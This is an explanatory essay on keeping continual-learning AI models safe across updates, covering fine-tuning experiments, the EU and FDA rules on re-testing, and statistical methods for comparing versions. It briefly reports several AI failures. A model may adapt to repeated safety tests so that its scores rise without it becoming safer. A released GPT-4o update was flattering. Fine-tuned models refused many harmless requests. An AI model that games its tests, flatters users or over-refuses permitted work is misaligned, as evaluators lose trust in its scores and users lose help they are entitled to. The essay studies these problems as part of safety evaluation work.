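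In January 2026, the post stated that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable models of the time. As far as public sources show, this is still true of model weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes deployed frontier models as frozen, with a chatbot's memories of its users stored in a separate database. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that no frontier model learns by changing its weights while in use. Neither source comes from a developer, so both are weak evidence about what companies run internally.

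If learning outside the weights counts, the statement is out of date. By October 2026, practice and notes were already helping models with frozen weights play Epoch AI's board game better. The Oxford post leaves such memory out of its definition because a harmful document is easy to delete, but someone has to notice the document before they can delete it. An agent that passed its safety tests with an empty memory may behave differently after six months of taking notes, so testers should also examine agents that have built up a memory.

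### Tests that feed the learner

Stephanie Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current safety tests cost too much to repeat constantly as a model drifts. She also warns that a continually learning model may adapt to tests it is given repeatedly, especially if the testers' reactions serve as feedback. Its scores could then rise without the model becoming any safer.

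Testers can avoid this adaptation by testing a copy of the model and then discarding it, since nothing the copy learns reaches the model in service. This requires the developer's cooperation, so outsiders who test through the public service cannot do it. Frozen models have a milder form of the problem, because developers who repeatedly use the same tests to choose between versions will come to favour versions that suit those tests.

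Chan suggests some checks that need fewer resources. Small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity can look for harmful behaviour during use, with a fraction of the resources a second language model would need. Metamorphic tests check that a model behaves consistently when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Testers can therefore find inconsistencies without an up-to-date list of correct answers, but a car that broke the law in the same way by day and by night would pass. According to Chan, nobody had yet applied these checks to continual learning, and they are unlikely to be enough.

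### A small survey of researchers

In an informal 2026 survey, AI safety researchers judged how soon models will learn continually. The survey defined an effective continual learner as an agent that makes lasting updates during use, learns efficiently from them and does not forget much.

The organisers received ten responses and reported nine. The five named respondents were two doctoral students at the University of Toronto, an undergraduate at McGill University with a research fellowship at Redwood Research, and one staff member each from Redwood and METR. Redwood studies the risks of advanced AI, and METR evaluates what AI models can do. The other four stayed anonymous.

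The respondents agreed on little. The organisers found every answer on the same side of the midpoint for only three of 18 numerical questions. Everyone thought the definition was at least passable, expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to corrupt a model through fine-tuning, and thought further work to clarify the concept would be valuable for safety. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

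Five of seven respondents thought there was a less than 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years, but four of six thought the first transformative AI (roughly, AI that could do most of the world's paid work) would more likely than not be such an agent. Eight of nine expected such agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected reflection to significantly change the goals of early transformative agents.

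The survey cannot show what the field as a whole thinks. The organisers call it low-effort, all questions were optional, and the organisers later rewrote much of the material that people had commented on. Even a random sample of nine would be too small. If a quarter of all researchers rejected a statement, there would still be a 7.5% chance that all nine accepted it. The wide disagreement is still a reason to write rules that work for both frozen and changing models.

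### Safety after several harmless updates

Developers can already test part of the Oxford argument by fine-tuning a model repeatedly. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that one round of fine-tuning on harmless data, such as school mathematics problems, made two open models comply with harmful requests more often. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the effect of three rounds in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026).

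They used three of the TRACE tasks: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on 5,000 examples of each task in turn, in all six possible orders. They used LoRA, which learns small additions to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. After each round, they gave each model 240 harmful requests and used a separate model to judge whether it had complied. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with, averaged over the six orders.

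| Model | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Range after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 57.9–76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 | 19.6–52.1 |

Both models ended less safe than they started in every order. On Llama-3, the science questions raised compliance to only 10% when they came first, but the models that learned them last ended at 48% on average. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with different random seeds, the standard deviation was under three points, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

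Most of the average increase came in the first round, and later rounds sometimes lowered the risk. In one training order, Mistral's compliance fell from 73% to 58% after the last round, which taught it to complete code. A team that tested only the final version would have missed the higher risk of the version before it.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a steadier decline. Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on medical, legal and then code data, and its scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias were averaged. The average fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6, with a larger drop each round. Two further rounds, on finance and science, lowered it to 24.9. The order of the first three domains hardly mattered here, as all six possible orders gave an average between 40.5 and 44.9 after three rounds.

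The combined score does not show which behaviours got worse. It dropped by 47.8 points in three rounds. A fall in refusals from 100% to zero would account for only 33.3 of those points, so the model must also have become less truthful or more biased.

These models are small by current standards, and both experiments used LoRA. The findings do not predict what happens when a large developer builds a new version and gives it fresh safety training. They are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own data and assumes the original safety results still apply.

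### What to measure, and against which version

A test that contains only harmful requests can make a bad remedy look good. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers in every round. Averaged over three task orders, this cut Mistral's compliance with harmful requests to 1%. But the model also refused 66% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 13% before any fine-tuning. Its scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

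They also trained Mistral to match the original model's outputs on the same 500 examples. It then complied with 47% of harmful requests and refused 18% of harmless ones. This kept Mistral close to its original behaviour, but the original had complied with 52% of harmful requests. A drift limit has the same weakness, because it preserves the tested version's faults along with its safeguards.

Some measures of drift also fail to distinguish good changes from bad ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive an update, which could be faster than testing thousands of prompts. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked one candidate mechanism, the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured how similar this direction was in the original and updated models,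 with 1 meaning no change. On Mistral, similarity fell to 0.74 after unprotected fine-tuning and to 0.72 after fine-tuning with replayed refusals. The unprotected model complied with 70% of harmful requests and the model trained with replay complied with 1%, so a drift limit based on this similarity would have treated the two almost alike.

The reference version matters too. Guo and colleagues propose a method, also called SafeAnchor, that restricts fine-tuning to changes that disturb safety-related directions in the weights as little as possible. After each round, it measures the refusal rate and adds safety training if the rate is more than 5% below the original model's. With this method, the combined safety score fell from 91.4 to 81.6 over five rounds.

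No single round lowered that score by more than about 3%, so a 5% limit on the drop from the previous version would never have triggered an alarm, even though the total loss was almost 11%. A 5% limit on the drop from the original version would have triggered one after the third round, when the score reached 85.2.

### Rules on when to test again

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed rules for the providers of the most advanced models in the European Union. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according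 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code requires light tests throughout a model's life, at points the company chooses, such as after a certain time or amount of training. Before release, it also requires a full assessment of risks such as the model helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or humans losing control of it.

A company must repeat the full assessment if it has good reason to think that something has materially undermined its case for considering the risks acceptable. Possible causes include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a new kind of use, a serious incident and evidence that earlier tests were misleading. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before users get the new version.

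For its most capable models, a company must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It is exempt if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

To count as similarly safe to a reference model, a model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data might pass the benchmark condition, because its dangerous capabilities need not have grown. It should fail the condition on known differences, but only if the company has tested refusals and found the loss.

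The rule for choosing the reference model is stronger. The model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published. A company therefore can't let safety slip a little with each version by comparing each new one only with the last. The Code also partly protects against the problem Chan describes, since companies may not store or analyse the questions and answers from outside tests without the testers' permission.

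The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get approval for some updates in advance, as its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains. A plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making them and assesses their impact (Jha, *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*). A manufacturer with an authorised plan can release the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance itself is not legally enforceable.

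For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in lung scans might plan to retrain it every three months on scans from new hospitals. The protocol might require each new version to find at least as many tumours as the authorised version on a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. A version that passes can go to hospitals without a new application. If the maker also wants the program to detect broken ribs, and the plan doesn't mention this, the maker has to submit a new application to the FDA.

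Many AI developers also have their own rules. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) counts at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, which describe the tests and precautions they intend to adopt as their models become more capable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and includes a section on updating model reports. A framework that applied only when models became more capable would miss the kind of harm seen in the fine-tuning experiments, which arose because models stopped refusing harmful requests rather than because they gained dangerous new abilities.

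The table compares the triggers. SafeAnchor is a technical method rather than a rule, but its trigger is the most precise.

| Source | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Material change in the model or its use, serious incident, or doubt about earlier tests | Full assessment, before release if the change is deliberate |
| EU Code, most capable models | Six months since the last report, with exceptions | Updated report based on a full assessment |
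| FDA, change within the plan | Each planned update | Checks set out in the plan |
| FDA, change outside the plan | Change that needs a new application | FDA review |
| SafeAnchor | Refusal rate more than 5% below the original model's | More safety training |

The FDA's approach suits scheduled updates best, because every version gets a test that the manufacturer and regulator agreed on beforehand. It works only if they can describe a good update in advance, which is feasible for a program that looks for tumours but much harder for a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. The EU Code covers unexpected changes better, but the company is the first to judge whether a change is material.

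### When a full re-test is enough

If developers release frozen versions, they can test each one fully before anyone uses it, and no weights change until the next release. Safety tests of a frozen version would therefore not expire, and drift limits and continuous monitoring of weights would be unnecessary. The Oxford post accepts this argument for frozen models, and it largely holds for the weights of current frontier models.

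Testing each version before release requires enough time. The EU Code gives 20 business days, about four weeks, as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. A team can test several versions in parallel and still release one every week, but each would reach users at least four weeks after training ended. That delay is tolerable for a chatbot with a major update every few months. The marketplace's fraud detector is not subject to the Code, and it would lose much of the benefit of monthly retraining if each test took four weeks. The Code lets companies reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, which can save time, but someone has to judge which parts are still valid after the update.

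The reply also holds only if people use exactly the system that the testers examined, including its system prompt, tools and memory. A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Customers who fine-tune a model create versions that its developer never tested, and one round of fine-tuning on harmless data raised Llama-3's compliance with harmful requests from 6% to as much as 30%.

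Finally, a complete re-test catches only the failures it covers, as OpenAI learned when it released the flattering GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy. A benchmark of successive versions can reduce this risk with little extra work. Its designers can keep two fixed sets of requests out of the training data, one harmful and one harmless but dangerous-sounding. They can then run both sets on every version and compare the results with those of the first version as well as the previous one. They should also add tests as new kinds of failure are discovered, and run them on the old versions too, to find which update introduced the fault.

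## Statistical reliability when one version after another is tested

A team that tests every version soon has a long list of small score differences, many of them due to chance. Suppose the marketplace runs two versions of its fraud detector on the same 1,000 payments and each gets 90% right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

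The average is the same, but the result has changed for 80 payments. If the 40 new errors block payments from honest customers whose payments used to go through, those customers will complain, even though the new version corrects 40 errors on other payments.

### Changes that the average hides

The 40 new errors are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of flips by all the test items, giving a rate of 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the items that the old version got right, giving 4.4%. The gap between the two rates widens as the old version's accuracy falls. If the old version had got only 400 payments right, the same 40 flips would still give 4% by the first formula but 10% by the second.

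Negative flips occur even when the task and data stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test photographs. With a smaller network, a second training run barely changed the error rate but produced negative flips on 6.4% of the photographs. A team that retrains from scratch can estimate how many flips to expect from chance by training the old version twice and counting the flips between the copies. Training the new network to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on items the old one got right, reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% but raised the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

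Sheng and Lu studied five updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each update raised average accuracy across their tasks by 4 to 20 points. But on a set of programming problems, each updated model failed at least 8% of those the previous version had solved (10 to 17 problems).

Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so some flips are only noise. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of Qwen 2,000 questions ten times each. The newer version was 2.8 points more accurate on average, but by Cacioli's criterion it did better on 306 questions and worse on 254. The criterion is too lenient, because it counts a change of two correct answers in ten. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a gap at least that large arises by luck about half the time. This problem doesn't undermine the Qwen result,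 since the number of correct answers typically changed by nine out of ten on the questions counted. The results for two versions of Llama are less reliable, because the changes were smaller and the paper gives two incompatible counts of them.

For Llama, Cacioli also compared the ten-run results with a single run. The single run flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not changed by the ten-run criterion, and it missed 179 of the 425 that had. (The abstract describes the 83 as 25% of unchanged questions, but they are 25% of flagged ones.) These figures are rough because the criterion is lenient, but a team that wants to know which questions an update broke should ask each one several times.

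Rolling back to an older version also causes flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judge search results and found that rolling back after a successful upgrade could break more judgements than the upgrade had.

### Comparing versions item by item

Counting flips also gives a more precise comparison of the averages. Let *a* be the number of items that only the new version gets right, *b* the number that only the old one gets right, and *n* the total. The difference in accuracy is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is

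√(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*

In the example, the standard error of the difference is √80/1,000, or 0.9 percentage points. A team that treated the two scores as independent would calculate √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 1.3 points. The paired standard error is smaller because the 920 payments with the same result under both versions add no noise to the difference. Without pairing, the team would need 2.25 times as many payments for the same precision.

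*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing language models item by item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that averaging several answers to each question lets researchers detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could in controlled experiments.

These formulas assume that the items are independent, which payments often are not. In the Coinbase replay, most of one week's confirmed frauds came from a single attack. If *n* items come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the test is only as precise as one with about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent items. For example, 1,000 payments in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 182 independent payments, and the standard error rises from 0.9 to 2.1 points. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups when estimating the error,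 as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. It cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Twelve releases, twelve chances of a false alarm

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one comparison out of 20 when nothing has changed. If the marketplace runs twelve independent tests in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. If it tests ten types of payment separately at every release, the chance is over 99%.

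The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the twelve releases is then tested at the 0.42% level, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. In the example, the smallest difference that triggers an alarm rises from 1.8 to 2.6 points, so the team misses more real losses. A true fall of two points would trigger the uncorrected test about 61% of the time, but the corrected one only about a quarter of the time. A team that corrects for repeated tests therefore also needs more test data.

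A team that doesn't know how many releases there will be can fix a series of levels that never adds up to more than 5%, as *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes for repeated releases. For example, release *t* could get 5%/(*t*(*t* + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first release and 0.03% for the twelfth. Late releases then get very strict tests, so a team that expects to continue for years might prefer to start a new 5% budget every year and accept a false alarm about once in 20 years.

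Because fraud labels arrive gradually, the team may also be tempted to recalculate an ordinary test every morning and stop at the first significant result. False alarms then become far more common than 5%, even for a single release. Sequential tests allow repeated checks. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the new version is worse, staking a fifth of the money on each flip being negative. A negative flip multiplies the money by 1.2 and a positive flip multiplies it by 0.8. If negative flips are no more common than positive ones, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check every day and raise the alarm at $20. If three-quarters of flips are negative, that takes about 37 flips, or about 460 payments when 8% of payments flip.

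*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether an update improved a language model, worsened it or changed its accuracy by less than a chosen tolerance. A second language model predicts the result for each prompt, and people label selected prompts one at a time until the evidence is conclusive. Prompts on which both versions give the same final answer need no label. The chance of a wrong decision stays below a chosen level no matter when labelling stops.

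The standard method rarely labels prompts that the predicting model is confident about. Because one wrong prediction among these would change the estimate so much, the gambler can place only tiny bets. As a result, the standard method needed more labels when prediction accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The new method labels confidently predicted prompts more often, and it needed the fewest labels in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Its guarantee covers one update and one fixed pool of prompts, so a team with twelve releases still has to divide its 5% among them.

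### Losses too small to trigger an alarm

If a team accepts any version that is at most one point less accurate than the last, accuracy can fall by twelve points over twelve releases, even if the team runs every test correctly. The safety scores in the SafeAnchor experiments fell in this way.

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that comparing each update with a fixed starting version prevents this build-up. If the tolerance is *η* and every estimate is within *ε* of the true score, no category of task can fall more than *η* + 2*ε* below its starting level, however many updates the team accepts. With a tolerance of one point and estimates accurate to within two points, the limit is five points.

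They also let a language model repeatedly edit a prompt for reasoning tasks and kept the edits that raised the average score. In 13 of 30 runs, the score in some category fell badly at some point while the average rose. The loss never appeared in the final prompts, so testing only those would have missed it. When they checked edits against the starting level or the best level so far, this happened in none of 30 runs. This stricter rule also rejects more updates. For the marketplace, the rule would be a mistake where the correct answers have changed, since a new version ought to do worse on last year's gift-card orders.

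### When test results guide development

Test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a team trains twelve candidates, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and each pair differs on 8% of items, as in the example. If the team releases the candidate with the highest score on 1,000 items, that score will be about one point too high on average, because the team has partly selected for luck. The error can grow if developers use the result to design the next candidates.

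In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show how much reusing a test set can inflate reported accuracy. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items with random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. A simulated analyst used the test set to check which of 10,000 features were related to the labels, built a classifier from 500 of them and scored it on the same test set. The reported accuracy was 63%.

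One remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the developers and the test set. For each model, the program compares the test score with the score on the training data. If the two are close, developers see only the training score. If not, they see the test score with random noise added, and the program deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget is used up. Developers can make a huge number of checks as long as few of them reveal overfitting. A large neural network often scores far higher on its training data than on any other data, which would use up the budget quickly. A team testing such a network would need to supply a separate validation set to use in place of the training data in the comparison.

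In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for competitions. A participant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise sees the old best again. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas it can grow with the square root when every score is published, as is usual. However, the amount of test data needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). The Ladder suits a contest better than a release schedule because it never reports that a version has got worse.

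*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for testing models that are released on a schedule. A team writes down a condition, such as "the new version is at least two points more accurate than the old one", along with the error and risk it will accept. The system calculates how many test items this requires, shows developers only whether each version passed, and alerts them when the test set is used up and must be replaced. The old set then becomes development data.

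Measuring one version's accuracy requires *n* = ln(1/*δ*)/(2*ε*²) test examples, where *ε* is the permitted error and *δ* is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For *H* versions, *δ* becomes *δ*/*H* if developers never see the results. If they see a pass or fail each time, *δ* becomes *δ*/2<sup>*H*</sup>, because any of 2<sup>*H*</sup> possible sequences of results could have shaped their work.

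The table applies the published formulas to twelve updates, with a permitted error of two points and 95% confidence.

| Method | What developers see | What is accurate to two points | Test labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test set for every update | Every score | Every score | 82,000 |
| One test set, results withheld | Nothing | Every score | 6,900 |
| ease.ml/ci | Pass or fail | Every score behind a pass or fail | 14,000 |
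| The Ladder, one-point margin | New best scores | The best score so far | 4.3 million |
| Reusable holdout, smallest budget | Training score or noisy test score | Every answer until the budget runs out | 26 million |

The last two numbers are large because the proofs cover far more than twelve submissions and were not designed to keep the numbers small. Raising the number of submissions from 12 to 1,000 increases the Ladder's requirement by only half. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their method prevented overfitting on the 10,000 random items when they used less noise. For a dozen updates a year, though, ease.ml/ci has by far the most useful guarantee.

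Comparing two versions takes more labels than measuring one, unless the versions mostly agree. Renggli and colleagues point out that only items on which the two versions' predictions differ need labels. If at most 10% of predictions change, they calculate that 2,188 labels per update are enough for an error of one point and 99.99% reliability. This figure assumes only one update. If 32 updates share a pool of items and developers see each result, the same formula gives about 6,800 labels per update. The marketplace's looser requirements in the table would take about 680 labels per update.

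All these guarantees assume that the test items come from an unchanging source. When fraud changes, a fraud-detection team has to replace its test set even if nobody has overfitted to it.

### How much overfitting there has been in practice

The worst case seems to be rare when people develop the models. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants repeatedly saw their scores on one part of the test data, and a hidden part decided the final ranking. The gap between the two scores, which shows how far participants had overfitted to the visible part, was typically under one percentage point among the best entries. In a speech-recognition contest, participants made 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 visible items, and the visible scores of the top entries did not overstate their performance.

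Other evidence supports this. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that models ranked nearly the same on newly collected ImageNet test photographs as on the original ones, which had been heavily reused for years. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of automated searches for good settings.

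This justifies reusing a test set for a year of monthly releases, with two reservations. First, a gap of one point is larger than many of the differences between methods in the benchmarks above, so it can still change a ranking. Second, automated optimisers search more extensively than people do. Hamm and Zhang cite a prompt-rewriting optimiser that scored 5 to 20 points higher on the examples it had used than on new ones. A team that lets such a program choose its updates should hide the test items from it and reveal only whether each update passed.

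### Fixed and refreshed test sets

With a fixed test set, scores from January and December are directly comparable, but by December the payments are a year old and include no card testing. A refreshed set stays relevant, but its difficulty changes. If the score rises from 85% to 86%, the new version may be better or the new payments may be easier. The team also loses the benefit of pairing, so the standard error in the earlier example returns to 1.3 points even if the difficulty stays the same.

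Live benchmarks such as LiveNewsBench and FinCutBench keep adding new questions, so sampling error affects every comparison between versions. FinCutBench has 200 questions per month, so for a model that gets half of them right, the difference between two months' scores has a standard error of five percentage points. A fall from 55% to 50% in one month is therefore weak evidence of a real decline.

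A team can link the old and new test sets by keeping some items in both. Suppose the old version gets 88% on the old set, the new version gets 85% on the new set, and the sets share 300 payments, called anchors. On the anchors, the old version gets 88% and the new one 90%. If the anchors are representative, the new version is two points better and would have scored 90% on the old set, so the new set is five points harder. But if 8% of results change between versions, 300 anchors give a standard error of 1.6 points, so the two-point gain could easily be chance. If the team replaces the anchors every month and chains twelve such links, the standard error grows to 5.7 points.

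Anchors fail when they stop being typical. They don't include tasks that arrived later, their correct answers can go out of date, and after a few years they may have leaked into training data. Leaked anchors look easier than they are, so the team wrongly concludes that the new items are harder.

The other way is to run one fixed model on every test set. Renggli and colleagues suggest this for detecting drift, but it does not measure difficulty by itself. In the invented evaluation matrix, M1 scores 90% on period 1 and 84% on period 2. If the team concluded from this drop that period 2 is six points harder, it would raise M2's score on period 2 from 91% to 97%. But M2 does worse on period 1, at 86%. M1's score fell because M1 was out of date, so the adjustment would give M2 six extra points for a difficulty that did not exist.

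A reference model trained on all periods, like the one behind TiC-LM's regret scores, avoids most of this error, but nobody can build it until the stream ends. A very weak reference model can't show whether questions got harder. FinCutBench's older models, for example, were already scoring at chance, so harder questions could not have lowered their scores, which makes them a weaker control than they seem.

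The safest way to compare versions when the test set changes is to save every version and run the old and new ones on each new test set. This restores the paired comparison, because both versions are scored on the same items. The team learns how much better the new version is on current data, which is usually what it needs to know. It doesn't learn whether 86% on today's test set is a greater achievement than 85% on last year's. Outsiders can't run this comparison once a company has withdrawn the old version.

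### One stream is one sample

Researchers usually repeat an experiment with several random seeds, which change a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and report how much the results vary. Every run still uses the same stream of data, so if a fraud ring happened to attack in month 5, the attack appears in month 5 of every run.

Suppose one update method's lead over another has a standard deviation of three points across companies' streams and one point across seeds on the same stream. With *S* streams and *R* seeds on each, the standard error of the average lead is √(3²/*S* + 1²/(*SR*)).

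| Streams | Seeds per stream | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.38 |

Researchers learn far more from ten runs on five streams than from a hundred runs on one. With only one stream, they cannot measure the variation between streams, which is larger than the variation between seeds. If they ran ten seeds on that stream, they would report a standard error of 0.3 points, a tenth of the real uncertainty about how the method would perform at another company.

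Cutting the stream into more periods adds little reliability, because neighbouring periods share customers, criminals and trends. The choice of cut can also change the ranking, as it did with the Czech network traffic. A large number of test items does not guarantee reliability either. One of the few Kaggle competitions with a large gap between visible and hidden scores had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests models on price charts, handles such dependence by counting each whole episode as one unit of evidence.

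If a new method is no better than its rival, it has a 1 in 16 chance of winning on all of four independent streams and a 1 in 32 chance of winning on all of five. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least five streams, even if the new method wins on every one. Independent streams are hard to find. Ten online shops, for example, may face the same criminal gangs and Christmas rush. If the results from any two shops have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for grouped items makes the ten streams equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Shops in different countries, or streams from different decades, would add more independent evidence.

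Some questions can be tested on only one stream of data. Li and colleagues, for example, used web pages from 2013 to 2024, and they can say with confidence which method did best on that history. More runs could not show whether their best replay ratio would also have won if the web had changed more slowly or more suddenly over the decade. Predicting which method will do best on the next decade of web pages means generalizing from one example.
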